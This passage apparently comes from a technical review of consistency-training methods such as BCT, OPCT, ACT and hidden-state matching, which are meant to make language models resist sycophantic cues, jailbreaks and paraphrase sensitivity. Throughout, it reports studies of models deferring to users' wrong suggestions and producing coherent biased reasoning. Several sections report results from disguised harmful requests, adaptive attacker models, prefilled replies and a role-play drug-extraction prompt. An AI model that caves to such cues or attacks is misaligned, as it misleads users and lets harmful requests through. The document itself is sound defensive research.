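A model sometimes picks the same wrong answer without a cue, so we subtract the "No cue" rate to measure a cue's effect. For "Are you sure?" and the order of texts, the measure is how often the model changes its answer, so a perfectly consistent model would score 0%. BCT reduced the effect of a suggested answer by 86%, from 23.0 points to 3.1. It reduced the average effect of the eight cues not used in training by 37%, from 42.5 points to 26.6.

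Those two percentages are relative to the original GPT-3.5, but the control alone reduced the effects to 16.5 and 37.4 points. Relative to the control, BCT's reductions are 81% and 29%, which are better estimates of what the cued pairs add.

Among the other cues, BCT helped a lot with "Are you sure?" and little with a wrong argument. It did no better than the control on the order of two texts, a cue that has no reference prompt because any comparison must present the texts in some order. It also did not help with ordinary paraphrases. Across ten paraphrases of each of 600 questions, the entropy of the answers was 1.01 bits for GPT-3.5 and 1.10 for both fine-tuned models.

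BCT also reduced coherent biased reasoning, the kind that is hardest to catch. Chua and colleagues rated responses to MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, without seeing which model wrote them. Coherent arguments for the cued answer made up 27.2% of GPT-3.5's responses, 21.9% of the control model's and 15.1% of the BCT model's. A human grader who can't verify every step might accept such an argument, and training on that grader's approval would then reward the bias.

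Half of the training data was ordinary instruction data. A mixture with only 2% cued pairs still cut the effect of the other cues by 34%, so the proportion doesn't seem to matter much. The instruction data helped preserve general ability. On MT-Bench, which grades responses to varied requests out of 10, the model scored 8.41 with it and 8.25 without it, against 8.35 for GPT-3.5. Accuracy on questions without cues fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, but the control's fell to 61.1%, so the cued pairs probably weren't the cause. Accuracy also fell from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks where the correct response is to repeat a user's mistake, and this loss looks like a result of learning to disregard users.

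### Why the targets should be fresh

Developers often reuse a file of good responses for each new model. Irpan and colleagues describe two ways such a file goes stale. Its responses may follow guidelines the developer has since changed (specification staleness), or they may come from a weaker model (capability staleness). BCT avoids both if the developer repeats step 1 with the current model. In a post about the paper, Irpan, Turner and colleagues add that a change in how the model answers reference prompts then carries over to cued prompts automatically. If a company decides its model should be less deferential, for example, it doesn't have to rewrite the sycophancy data.

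To test capability staleness, they fine-tuned five newer models on responses that Chua and colleagues had generated with GPT-3.5-Turbo, and compared the results with BCT on fresh targets. The table gives accuracy on MMLU without cues.

| Model | Before training | Fresh targets | Stale targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 61.0% | 61.6% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.9% | 66.0% | 65.3% |
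| Gemma 3 27B | 81.4% | 82.3% | 79.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.3% | 89.1% | 66.4% |

Gemini lost 24 points when trained on stale targets and also became more sycophantic. It resisted the user's wrong suggestion 81.4% of the time, down from 86.0% before training. Training on fresh targets raised the rate to 89.2%.

A weak teacher can't be the whole explanation, because the second-largest loss was in Gemma 2 2B, the least accurate of the five, while the 27-billion-parameter version lost nothing. Another possible cause is that the training text is unlike what the model would write itself. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the reasoning ability that models lose in safety training to this mismatch. The paper also counts fixed copies of a model's own earlier responses as mismatched, so fresh targets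 may reduce the problem without removing it.

The evidence from refusal training is mixed. The stale targets there came from the previous generation of models, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84.9% on MMLU with stale targets and 85.4% with fresh ones, a difference within the margin of error. With stale targets, it answered more of the harmless requests that look harmful (87.5% against 73.1% on one test), but disguised harmful requests also succeeded more often (11.2% against 2.9%). Targets from a recent predecessor may therefore be good enough, and the large loss with GPT-3.5's responses is closer to a worst case.

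### Letting the model write its own response to the cue

Even fresh BCT targets come from a model that never saw the cue. During training, the model reads the cued prompt followed by a response that is already on the right track, so it gets no practice at correcting itself once it has started to give in. On-policy consistency training (OPCT), which appeared in May 2026, has the model write its own response to the cued prompt. A second copy of the model, which sees the reference prompt instead, then scores every token of that response. "On-policy" means that the training text comes from the model's current behaviour. The objective is

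$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPCT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde x)} \left[ \sum_t \log \frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid \tilde x, y_{<t})}{p_{\bar\theta}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \right]$$

where the bar marks the scoring copy, which the training step treats as fixed. This is the KL divergence in the opposite direction from BCT's. In the example above, the model answers A with probability 0.7, and the scoring copy gives A only 0.1, for a penalty of $\log(0.7/0.1) = 1.95$. When the model answers B, the term is $\log(0.3/0.9) = -1.10$, which counts in its favour. The average is 1.03, compared with 0.79 in BCT's direction, and both reach zero when the cue no longer makes a difference.

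For longer responses, the choice of text matters more than the direction of the divergence. If the model begins, "The user seems sure about Sydney," the scoring copy assigns that sentence a very low probability because its prompt doesn't include the user's opinion. The model is therefore penalized well before its final answer. It would be penalized equally for mentioning the user's opinion in order to reject it, which could teach it to stop mentioning cues.

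OPCT was tested on sycophancy with three reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Nemotron-30B and gpt-oss-20b. The models were trained on about 5,000 multiple-choice questions and tested on 2,000 others, with differently worded cues. The supervised version is BCT with targets the model wrote in advance.

| Rate of choosing the user's wrong answer | Before training | Supervised | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.5% | 12.9% | 8.6% |
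| Nemotron-30B | 18.8% | 12.0% | 8.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10.9% | 8.7% | 6.7% |
| Average | 15.4% | 11.2% | 8.1% |

The models choose the same wrong options about 5.7% of the time when no user suggests them. Subtracting that baseline leaves an average effect of 9.7 points before training, 5.5 after supervised training and 2.4 after OPCT, so the relative advantage of OPCT is larger than it appears from the raw rates.

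They also tested refusals on the two smaller Qwen3 models (4B and 8B) and gpt-oss-20b. On a fixed set of disguised harmful requests, the two methods did about equally well, and at most 4% of the requests succeeded against any trained model. In a harder test, another language model attacked each target, adapting to its replies over up to forty attempts per request. Before training, the attacker succeeded on 94% to 100% of requests. On the three models respectively, it succeeded on 17%, 12% and 0% after BCT, and on 0%, 1% and 0% after OPCT. The test had only 83 requests, but the differences between the two methods on the Qwen models are too large to be chance.

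In a third experiment, the extra text went in the scoring copy's prompt. It was a safety fact, for example that dry ice needs ventilation, while the prompt for the model being trained contained only a question about using dry ice in a closed storeroom. The aim is for the model to recall the warning when it is not in the prompt, so the two prompts are not variants with the same correct response in the usual sense. In areas absent from the training data, such as child safety, OPCT beat supervised training on two of three models and matched it on the third.

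### Where the 28-point loss came from

The most striking loss reported for the supervised version is a 28-point drop on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. This figure most likely refers to gpt-oss-20b after sycophancy training. There, the supervised version lost 15 to 35 points on each of three ability tests, while OPCT stayed within about 7 points of the original model. The supervised version lost this much even though its training was only one pass over about 12,000 cued pairs at a low learning rate. An earlier attempt went worse. Some of its targets contained no reasoning because the model had run out of tokens while writing them, and training on those targets taught it to skip reasoning altogether. The developers removed them before the final run.

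Refusal training gave different losses. The table also includes GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions, and IFEval, which checks whether responses follow explicit instructions, such as those on length and format.

| Model and test | Before training | BCT | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA | 40.9% | 39.4% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, IFEval | 84.3% | 45.3% | 68.4% |
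| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 80.8% | 57.4% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 57.1% | 16.7% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, IFEval | 84.1% | 76.9% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, MATH-500 | 90.6% | 6.8% | 88.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b, GPQA | 62.6% | 3.5% | 57.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b, IFEval | 74.1% | 10.2% | 62.1% |

Guessing would score about 25% on GPQA, so a model that scores 3.5% is mostly failing to give a usable answer. This also explains why the attacker never succeeded against gpt-oss-20b after BCT, since the model hardly answered anything. OPCT did much better on that model, but it still lowered Qwen3-8B's score on MATH-500 by over 21 points and Qwen3-4B's score on IFEval by 16 points, so on-policy training doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its abilities.

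These losses are far larger than the 1.4 points that Chua and colleagues measured or the 1.2 points that Irpan and colleagues measured on Gemini after sycophancy training. Several differences could account for this:

- GPT-3.5 wrote short reasoning, and Irpan and colleagues switched Gemini's thinking off. The OPCT experiments used mostly models that write long reasoning before they answer, and a small fault in how a model reasons can ruin a long mathematical solution without affecting a multiple-choice question about facts.
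- Chua and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of instruction data, whereas the supervised sycophancy runs in the OPCT experiments used cued pairs alone.
- Irpan and colleagues tried several learning rates and chose the run with the best combination of low sycophancy and high MMLU accuracy, which favours runs with little loss. When they selected runs by refusal behaviour instead, Gemini scored 85.4% on MMLU after BCT, about 5 points below the untrained model.
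- For refusals, the OPCT developers trained gpt-oss-20b with BCT for nine passes over the data, while Irpan and colleagues used one.

The first two differences seem to matter most for the 28-point loss, because that run made only one pass. But no experiment has varied these differences one at a time, so the loss shows what supervised consistency training can do to a reasoning model under one recipe. Better data mixing might prevent much of the loss.

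The comparison between OPCT and BCT has a similar weakness. In the refusal experiments on the Qwen models, BCT used a learning rate ten times as high as OPCT's, so OPCT's lower learning rate may explain part of its advantage. OPCT is also slower because the model generates new responses throughout training. The three OPCT sycophancy runs took about 48 hours in total, compared with about 2.5 hours for six supervised runs.

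## Training hidden states to match across prompt variants

Methods that train on answers don't constrain how the model reaches them. The methods in this section penalise the distance between two variants' hidden states, the vectors that make up the internal state. Each prompt then provides thousands of numbers to match at every layer and position, not just one answer. But the developer has to decide which of those numbers to compare.

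### Choosing what to compare

Matching the residual stream is the strictest option, because it carries everything later layers receive. One could instead match a vector inside the feed-forward step or the attention weights, which set how much each position takes from each earlier one.

Matching a single position may not be enough. The first token of the response depends directly on the last layer's vector at the final prompt position, but every later token also draws on earlier positions through attention. If those positions still carry the effect of a cue, a response can start well and then go wrong. Matching every layer and position makes this less likely, but it may also erase information the model needs, such as whether the user expressed an opinion.

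For a related purpose, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Makes Might*, aligned a model's correct solutions to the same mathematics problem at a single position, just before the answer. In Qwen3 models, the last-layer states of correct solutions had a cosine similarity of about 0.4 during the reasoning, about 0.84 just before the answer, and above 0.9 in the answer itself. The states just before the answer could therefore be brought somewhat closer without forcing different lines of reasoning to look alike. Adding a loss at that position, with a weight of 0.001, raised average accuracy on eight mathematics tests by 3.8 to 6.2 points.

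The choice of distance measure affects how much each layer counts. Liu and Chu found that distances between states grow with depth, so an average of squared distances over all layers mostly reflects the late layers. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so it weights the layers more evenly.

The developer also has to decide which state, if either, stays fixed. If training adjusts both, they can move toward each other, which may damage the response to the reference prompt, or both can collapse to the same constant vector. Most methods prevent these problems by fixing one state as the target, adding a loss term that penalizes incorrect answers, or both.

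### Activation consistency training

Irpan and colleagues introduced activation consistency training (ACT) in the same paper as their tests of BCT. They had found that overwriting a cued prompt's states with the reference states reduces sycophancy, and ACT trains the model to produce those states by itself. Let $x$ be the reference prompt, $\tilde x$ the cued prompt, $\theta_0$ the original weights, $L$ the number of layers and $M$ the set of matched positions $(t,\tilde t)$. The loss is

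$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{L\,|M|}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\,\sum_{(t,\tilde t)\in M}\big\lVert h^{\theta}_{\ell,\tilde t}(\tilde x) - h^{\theta_0}_{\ell,t}(x)\big\rVert^2$$

The second vector comes from the original weights and never changes, so training can change only the cued state. The loss is computed only on the prompt, so there are no target responses to become outdated.

In the earlier model, the final state is two numbers, $(a,b)$, and Canberra's score is $a$ while Sydney's is 0. The reference prompt gives (2.2, 1) and a probability of 0.90 for Canberra. If adding "I think it's Sydney" moves the state to (−0.8, 3), the probability falls to 0.31. The states differ by (−3, 2), so the loss, which is the squared distance, is 9 + 4 = 13. Correcting $a$ alone would return the probability to 0.90 but leave a loss of 4, while correcting $b$ alone would reduce the loss to 9 without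 changing the probability. ACT weights the two numbers equally, so part of the training goes into removing differences that don't affect the answer.

Irpan and colleagues multiply the hidden-state loss by 0.0001, whereas the BCT loss has a weight of 1. They chose 0.0001 because it worked well across model sizes, and they note that even small gradients from hidden states can change behaviour a lot. The weight is probably this small partly because the vectors have so many entries. If 4,000 entries each differ by 1, the squared distance is 4,000, and the weight reduces it to 0.4, a normal size for a cross-entropy loss.

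### Why ACT suits added cues better than paraphrases

Irpan and colleagues first matched all token positions, but this led to divergent behaviour. They then compared only the shared suffix, the longest run of tokens with which both prompts end. How much this covers depends on the variant:

| Variant of "What is the capital of Australia?" | Shared suffix |
|---|---|
| "I think it's Sydney. What is the capital of Australia?" | The whole question |
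| "What is the capital of Australia? I think it's Sydney." | Only the marker that ends the prompt |
| "Which city serves as Australia's capital?" | The question mark and the end marker |

The rule works best when the cue comes first. Every matched position then holds the same word in both prompts, and the model can bring the loss close to zero by not attending to the cue.

A paraphrase has no added cue for the model to ignore. The model would have to produce the same vector from different words, and the matching rule applies only to the last one or two positions. Those positions matter because the model has read the whole question by then, but the response also draws on all the earlier words, which the loss doesn't cover. Irpan and colleagues tested ACT only on added cues.

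The rule also makes ACT weaker against cues at the end of a prompt. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that ACT is less effective against disguised harmful requests that put extra text there, although it still made those disguises less successful.

### ACT compared with BCT

On the four Gemma models, ACT and BCT did about equally well against sycophancy. The table shows how often each model resisted a user's wrong suggestion on MMLU questions, and how ACT changed its accuracy when there was no suggestion.

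| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT | Change in accuracy with ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | −2.4 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | +0.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | +0.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | +1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | −2.5 |

On Gemini, the strongest model tested, ACT's 0.7-point gain on sycophancy is within the margin of error and came with a loss of accuracy. Irpan and colleagues' conclusion that the methods are equally good on sycophancy therefore doesn't hold for Gemini.

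The gap is much wider for harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals. The next table shows results averaged over two sets of these requests, and over two sets of harmless requests that look harmful.

| Model | Attacks that succeed: before | BCT | ACT | Harmless requests answered: before | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 46.8% | 9.5% | 19.4% | 82.5% | 79.8% | 81.6% |
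| Gemma 2 27B | 57.9% | 10.5% | 19.1% | 83.9% | 81.3% | 85.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 27.0% | 57.8% | 93.8% | 89.2% | 94.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.0% | 14.7% | 47.5% | 95.1% | 91.2% | 97.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.5% | 5.7% | 38.1% | 93.8% | 75.5% | 88.3% |

BCT blocked far more attacks than ACT on every model, but it also made every model refuse more harmless requests. On Gemini, 38.1% of attacks succeeded after ACT and 5.7% after BCT. The model answered 88.3% of harmless requests after ACT and 75.5% after BCT. Irpan and colleagues speculate that ACT teaches a model to detect unsafe prompts with few false alarms but many misses.

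ACT's advantage on harmless requests is less certain than BCT's advantage on attacks. The evaluation used only 191 harmless requests, and on Gemini the 95% intervals for the two methods overlap slightly. Another language model judged whether each response was a refusal, and when Irpan and colleagues checked a sample of difficult cases, they agreed with it 79% of the time. They also chose each final model by a score that combined safety and helpfulness. Some other BCT runs on Gemini were less safe but more helpful, so a milder BCT run might answer as many harmless requests as ACT and still block more attacks.

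The two methods also produce different kinds of refusal. Asked to play a boastful expert and explain how to extract a drug ingredient, the Gemini model trained with BCT refused in standard phrases, while the one trained with ACT stayed in character but gave only warnings. BCT trains on the exact wording of refusals, which may make the model's responses more uniform.

Training Gemini with both losses gave almost the same result as BCT alone, with 6.6% of attacks succeeding and 75.7% of harmless requests answered. Irpan and colleagues suspect that the BCT loss dominated because the ACT loss had such a small weight, so a better balance might help.

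They also restricted ACT's changes to the second half of the layers in Gemma 2 2B. Resistance to wrong suggestions fell from 64.0% to 60.0%, while accuracy rose from 58.6% to 60.0%. They take this as evidence that sycophancy doesn't arise only in the late layers, but the evidence is weak because the two versions' combined scores, 0.612 and 0.600, had overlapping intervals.

### Matching the feed-forward step or the attention weights

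Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, kept the general approach of ACT but compared other vectors. The feed-forward step, also called the MLP, expands the vector at each position into a longer one, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result. MLP consistency training (MLPCT) compares the longer vectors just before compression. If $m_{\ell,t}$ is the vector for the reference prompt, $\tilde m_{\ell,t}$ the vector for the cued prompt and $n$ the number of shared tokens, the loss is

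$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLPCT}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell}\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}\frac{\tilde m_{\ell,t}\cdot m_{\ell,t}}{\lVert\tilde m_{\ell,t}\rVert\,\lVert m_{\ell,t}\rVert}\right)$$

This is 0 when every pair of vectors points the same way and 1 when every pair is at right angles. Training uses LoRA to change only the attention parameters and leaves the MLP's parameters frozen. The model therefore has to learn to move information between positions so that the MLP computes nearly the same thing with or without the cue.

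Attention consistency training (AttCT) compares the attention weights directly. Each layer has $H$ attention heads, and at each position a head divides its attention among the available positions in shares that add up to 1. Let $A_{\ell,k,t}$ be the shares of head $k$ for the reference prompt and $\tilde A_{\ell,k,t}$ those for the cued prompt. With JS for the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AttCT}} = \frac{1}{L H n}\sum_{\ell,k,t}\mathrm{JS}\big(A_{\ell,k,t},\,\tilde A_{\ell,k,t}\big)$$

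Suppose a head divides its attention equally between "capital" and "Australia", and a cue then takes 40%, leaving 30% for each word. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.16, but the KL divergence of the cued shares from the reference shares is infinite because the cue's share is zero in the reference. Gautam and colleagues chose the Jensen–Shannon divergence partly because it stays finite in such cases.

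Small changes to the loss can greatly affect how well the training works. In Gemma 3 4B, a user's suggestion made the model 53.2 points more likely to choose the suggested option. MLPCT reduced this effect to 7.0 points with cosine distance, 16.4 with mean squared distance, and 35.8 with mean squared distance on vectors scaled to length 1. Gautam and colleagues attribute the last result to discarding information about magnitude, but cosine distance ignores magnitude too. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance summed over entries is exactly twice the cosine distance. A more likely cause is that averaging over thousands of entries makes the loss thousands of times smaller.

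It is also unclear which layers to compare. MLPCT worked best with all of them, while AttCT did at least as well with only the last quarter.

### Where matching states works and where it fails

Gautam and colleagues compared the methods on several tasks, each time training and testing on the same one. In this table, lower is better:

| Task and measure | Before training | BCT | ACT | MLPCT | AttCT |
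|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy: share of the cue's effect that remains | 100% | 78% | 4% | 19% | 2% |
| Disguised harmful requests: success rate | 35% | 36% | – | 37% | 27% |
| Facts about a harmful figure: model answers as that person | 93% | 0% | 39% | 0% | 49% |
| Attacker writes the start of the reply: extra harmful compliance | 52% | 0% | 50% | – | 46% |
| Twenty rejections in a row: responses with strong signs of distress | 62% | 0% | 90% | 89% | 85% |

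The first two rows are averages over five models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families, and each remaining row covers a single model.

All three hidden-state methods look far better than BCT at reducing sycophancy, but BCT did unusually badly in Gautam and colleagues' tests. It removed 22% of the effect, compared with 86% in Chua and colleagues' tests. It also did nothing against disguised harmful requests, although Irpan and colleagues had used it to cut the success rate of such requests on Gemma 3 27B from 66.0% to 14.7%. Gautam and colleagues trained small adapters for one pass over 4,000 sycophancy prompts and for 500 steps on harmful requests, which may be too little for BCT. Their results show that matching hidden states can remove most of a cue's effect with little training, but not that it works better than well-tuned BCT.

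Gautam and colleagues contradict themselves about whether they tested ACT on disguised harmful requests. They write in the main text that AttCT did best but was within error bars of ACT, and in the caption to the per-model results that they did not evaluate ACT on this task. Their summary table lists success rates for ACT, but these are identical to BCT's on all three sets of requests (25%, 23% and 36%). Another table gives general accuracy for models trained on this task with ACT, so they may have trained these models without testing them against attacks. The ACT figures are therefore unusable, and Irpan and colleagues' results are better evidence.

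AttCT's average on this task also combines opposite effects in different models. On one set of requests, the success rate fell from 51% to 23% in Gemma 3 4B and from 49% to 24% in Gemma 3 27B, but rose from 6% to 27% in Qwen3-4B, which had refused nearly everything before training.

In the third task, the prompt contains 32 harmless facts about a figure such as Stalin, and the untrained model usually starts answering as that person. MLPCT stopped this completely, but it also lowered the average answer safety score for harmless figures such as Marie Curie from 90 to 60, on a scale from 0 to 100. BCT raised that average from 90 to 100.

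Matching prompt states can't work when an attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. Those words come after the prompt, so they can't affect the model's hidden states on the prompt, and the loss is zero from the start. The zero loss doesn't explain why extra compliance in Gemma 3 27B rose from 36% to 80% after ACT. The table has no figure for MLPCT alone because Gautam and colleagues found that it degraded the model's performance and reported attack results only for MLPCT combined with BCT.

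The task with twenty rejections has a similar problem. The reference prompt contains only the original question, so most of the conversation has no counterpart whose hidden states could serve as a target. BCT can still be applied, because it needs only a calm response for the model to imitate. In a post about the paper, Gautam and colleagues recommend hidden-state methods when a cue surrounds an otherwise unchanged request, and BCT when the fault develops over the course of a response or conversation.

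They also report that training preserved general ability. However, for both Gemma models, all eight scores after training equal the untrained model's score to three decimal places. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the evaluation may have used the untrained models by mistake. Accuracy on MMLU, which did vary between runs, stayed within 2 points after sycophancy training.

### Contrastive losses for paraphrases

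Paraphrases can't be matched word by word, but a method can compare one vector per prompt. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, used the state at the last token. Let $h$ be that state for an instruction and an input, such as "Is this sentence grammatical?" followed by a sentence. Let $h^+$ be the state for a paraphrased instruction with the same input, and $h^-_j$ the state for the original instruction with an input whose answer is different. The loss is

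$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} = -\log\frac{e^{\cos(h,h^+)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(h,h^+)/\tau}+\sum_j e^{\cos(h,h^-_j)/\tau}}$$

with $\tau = 0.05$. It pulls paraphrases together and pushes inputs with different answers apart. With one such input, and similarities of 0.9 to the paraphrase and 0.8 to the other input, the loss is 0.13. If the model gave all three prompts the same state, the loss would rise to 0.69, so making everything alike is no longer a solution. Yan and colleagues also add the usual cross-entropy loss on the correct answer.

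In their notation, the state $h$ covers the instruction, the input and the correct output, so the model has apparently already read the answer by the point where its states are compared. This may be a weakness, because the state just before the answer would be more relevant to which answer the model gives.

They trained Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, and compared it with the same model trained on the same data without the contrastive loss. Average accuracy on ten language tasks was:

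| Change to the instruction | Without contrastive loss | With contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2% | 71.1% |
| Misspelt words | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Replaced words | 63.1% | 67.5% |
| Random characters at the end | 65.8% | 68.8% |
| Paraphrase | 67.9% | 69.4% |

The average gain in the table is 2.9 points, though the abstract gives 2.5. Accuracy rose least on paraphrased instructions, by 1.5 points, even though paraphrases were the only variants in the training data. It rose 1.9 points on unchanged instructions, so the gap between the two grew slightly, from 1.3 points to 1.7. On this measure, the contrastive loss made the model more accurate but no less sensitive to paraphrasing.

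*Enforcing Logical Invariance in Large Language Models via Symmetry Pair Training* (Yadla) reports a much larger gain on logic problems. Its method, contrastive consistency tuning, penalises differences between the internal representations of logically equivalent prompts and uses a cross-entropy term to guard against trivial solutions. In Llama-3 8B and Mistral-7B, the rate of contradictory answers was 19 to 20 points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning, and accuracy was preserved. Five logical rules generate the pairs, so the method doesn't need a paraphrasing model or a similarity check to establish that the prompts are equivalent. But most rewordings by users don't resemble logical rewrites such as changing "every bird has wings" to "nothing without wings is a bird".

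### Soft prompts and artificial paraphrases

A soft prompt is a small set of extra trainable vectors that a model takes as input along with the text. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, trained soft prompts to make the representations of equivalent instructions more similar. They report that this consistently improved robustness to new wordings. Training only a few vectors also limits how much a trivial solution could damage the model.

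Their test data are closer to real use than most, because 36 graduate students wrote the 319 new instructions by hand. The new instructions lowered the average accuracy of five models by 2.2 to 5.6 points compared with instructions from training. For Flan-T5-XXL, a familiar instruction for the wrong task worked better on average than an unfamiliar one for the right task. Accuracy fell less on the benchmark where the new instructions produced states closer to those of familiar ones. This supports the idea of bringing the states together, but it is only a correlation.

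Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, train without any written paraphrases. Their method, latent adversarial paraphrasing, adds a vector $\delta$ to the hidden states at one layer as an artificial paraphrase. It first looks for the largest $\delta$ that hardly changes how well the model predicts a good response:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \lVert\delta\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad |J_\delta - J_0| \le \epsilon$$

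Here $J_0$ is the model's loss on that response without the added vector $\delta$, and $J_\delta$ is the loss with it. The method then holds $\delta$ fixed and trains the model to give the good response. No loss term pulls the two states together, so the model learns to respond well even when they differ. The limit $\epsilon$ and some ordinary fine-tuning guard against learning from meaningless noise.

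They based this on a measurement in Llama-2-13b-chat. Response quality tended to fall more when the worst paraphrase's hidden state was farther from the original prompt's, with a moderate correlation of 0.36.

The limit on the loss doesn't guarantee that $\delta$ resembles a paraphrase. In the two-number model, $b$ could grow indefinitely without affecting the answer, and training against that change would achieve nothing. In Fu and Barez's experiments, $\delta$ kept growing at a similar rate whether the limit was tight or loose, as one would expect if it mostly grew in directions that don't affect the model's output.

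The measured gains are small. On 100 user requests with ten human-checked paraphrases each, a judge compared the models' responses with GPT-4's:

| Training of Llama-3-8B | Win rate on the worst paraphrase | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.4% | 15.4% |
| Output agreement (swarm distillation) | 3.1% | 11.6% |
| Latent adversarial paraphrasing | 2.0% | 15.5% |

Another table in the paper lists the last method at 5.0% and 17.9% on the same model and test. This difference is several times larger than the gain over ordinary fine-tuning, so the gain could be noise. On Mistral-7B, the win rate on the worst paraphrase rose from 0.0% to 1.6%, and the average rose from 12.6% to 14.1%. The best result came when Fu and Barez followed the method with training on human-style preferences, which brought the average win rate to 31.5%, compared with 24.6% when ordinary fine-tuning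 came first. The worst-case rate was about 5% either way.

### Using hidden states to decide where to train

*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) studies MedGemma-4B, a model that answers questions about medical images. In one case, the model answered yes to "Is there pleural effusion?" and no to "Is pleural fluid present?" for the same X-ray. Sadanandan and Behzadan traced part of the difference to a feature in layer 17 and placed LoRA adapters in layers 15 to 19.

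Their loss, however, compares only the probabilities of yes and no. If $p$ and $q$ are those probabilities under the two wordings and $y$ is the correct answer, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p)\big] - \lambda\big[\log p(y)+\log q(y)\big]$$

Without the second part, the guard, the model answered yes to everything. With it, the share of questions whose answer changed with the wording fell from 14.6% to 4.4% (about 23 to 7 of 158). Accuracy went from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. On a second set of X-rays, the share of questions whose answer changed with the wording fell from 13.6% to 7.8%.

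These gains are evidence for training on outputs, not for matching states. The analysis of hidden states also didn't show the best place to train, since Sadanandan and Behzadan reduced the differences between wordings more with adapters in the early layers.

### How much of the evidence concerns paraphrases

Very little of the evidence for matching hidden states comes from real paraphrases. The large effects on sycophancy all come from adding cues to a prompt, which leaves the original request intact, so its words are easy to match between the two versions. Yadla's pairs are logical transformations, and Fu and Barez test on paraphrases but never match the states of two texts. Sun and colleagues use the most realistic rewordings, but their models date from 2023 or earlier.

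Measuring what the hidden-state loss adds requires training the same model on the same paraphrases with and without it. Yan and colleagues came closest to this comparison. They gained 1.5 points of accuracy on paraphrased instructions but did not narrow the gap to the original wording. For a developer whose main problem is paraphrasing, there is better evidence for starting with training on outputs.

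## Steering a variant's state toward the reference prompt's state

The training methods described so far change a model's weights. Researchers can instead change the internal state while the model runs. Activation patching overwrites the state with one from a run on the reference prompt. Activation steering adds a correction to the state, which can be the same for every prompt or depend on the state itself.

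### Overwriting the state

Activation patching takes three runs, as *PatchLens* (2026) explains. The first records the model's states on the reference prompt. The second is an ordinary run on the variant. The third repeats the second but replaces chosen states with the recorded ones. If the answer moves toward the reference answer, the patched-in states were enough to cause the change. If it doesn't, the relevant information was somewhere else.

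Irpan and colleagues tried this on Gemma 2 2B before they designed ACT, using MMLU questions with a wrong suggestion from the user. They left-padded the prompts to equal length, overwrote the states at every layer and prompt position with the reference prompt's states, and let the model write its response without further changes. The model resisted the suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% without overwriting and 65% when they overwrote only layer 20.

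The 86% from full patching is probably close to the maximum. Without any suggestion, this model gets 39% of MMLU questions wrong, so if its errors are spread evenly across the three wrong options, it would pick the suggested one about 13% of the time. By that estimate, full patching removed nearly all of the suggestion's effect, and patching layer 20 alone removed about two-fifths. ACT scored 64.0% on the same model, about the same as patching one layer.

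Liu and Chu patched one layer at a time, between prompt templates instead of between cued and reference prompts. They then compared the log probability of the correct answer with the other template's. (They call this activation steering, but it is overwriting.) For Qwen1.5-4B on the ARC Challenge, the results were:

| Where they overwrote the state | Average gap in log probability | Share of the gap removed |
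|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2.49 | – |
| A quarter of the way up | 1.66 | 33% |
| Halfway up | 1.06 | 57% |
| Three-quarters of the way up | 0.73 | 71% |

A gap of 2.49 means the two probabilities differ by a factor of about 12, and a gap of 0.73 means a factor of about 2. The gap shrank in the same way in all eleven models and on all four multiple-choice tests.

This is good evidence that the difference between states causes part of the difference between answers. The trend with depth is less informative, because a later replacement leaves fewer layers in which the two runs can differ. Replacing the final vector would copy the other template's answer. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) uses patching to study how added prefixes change a model's answers to logic problems, and it leaves out the last layer for this reason.

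Patching late layers also works on prompts that aren't equivalent. When Scott and colleagues swapped states between two contexts of an ambiguous word, the share of the ten most probable tokens that matched the source context rose from about 0.3 in the early layers to 0.95 in the late ones. The contexts had different meanings, so successful patching doesn't show whether two prompts should get the same answer.

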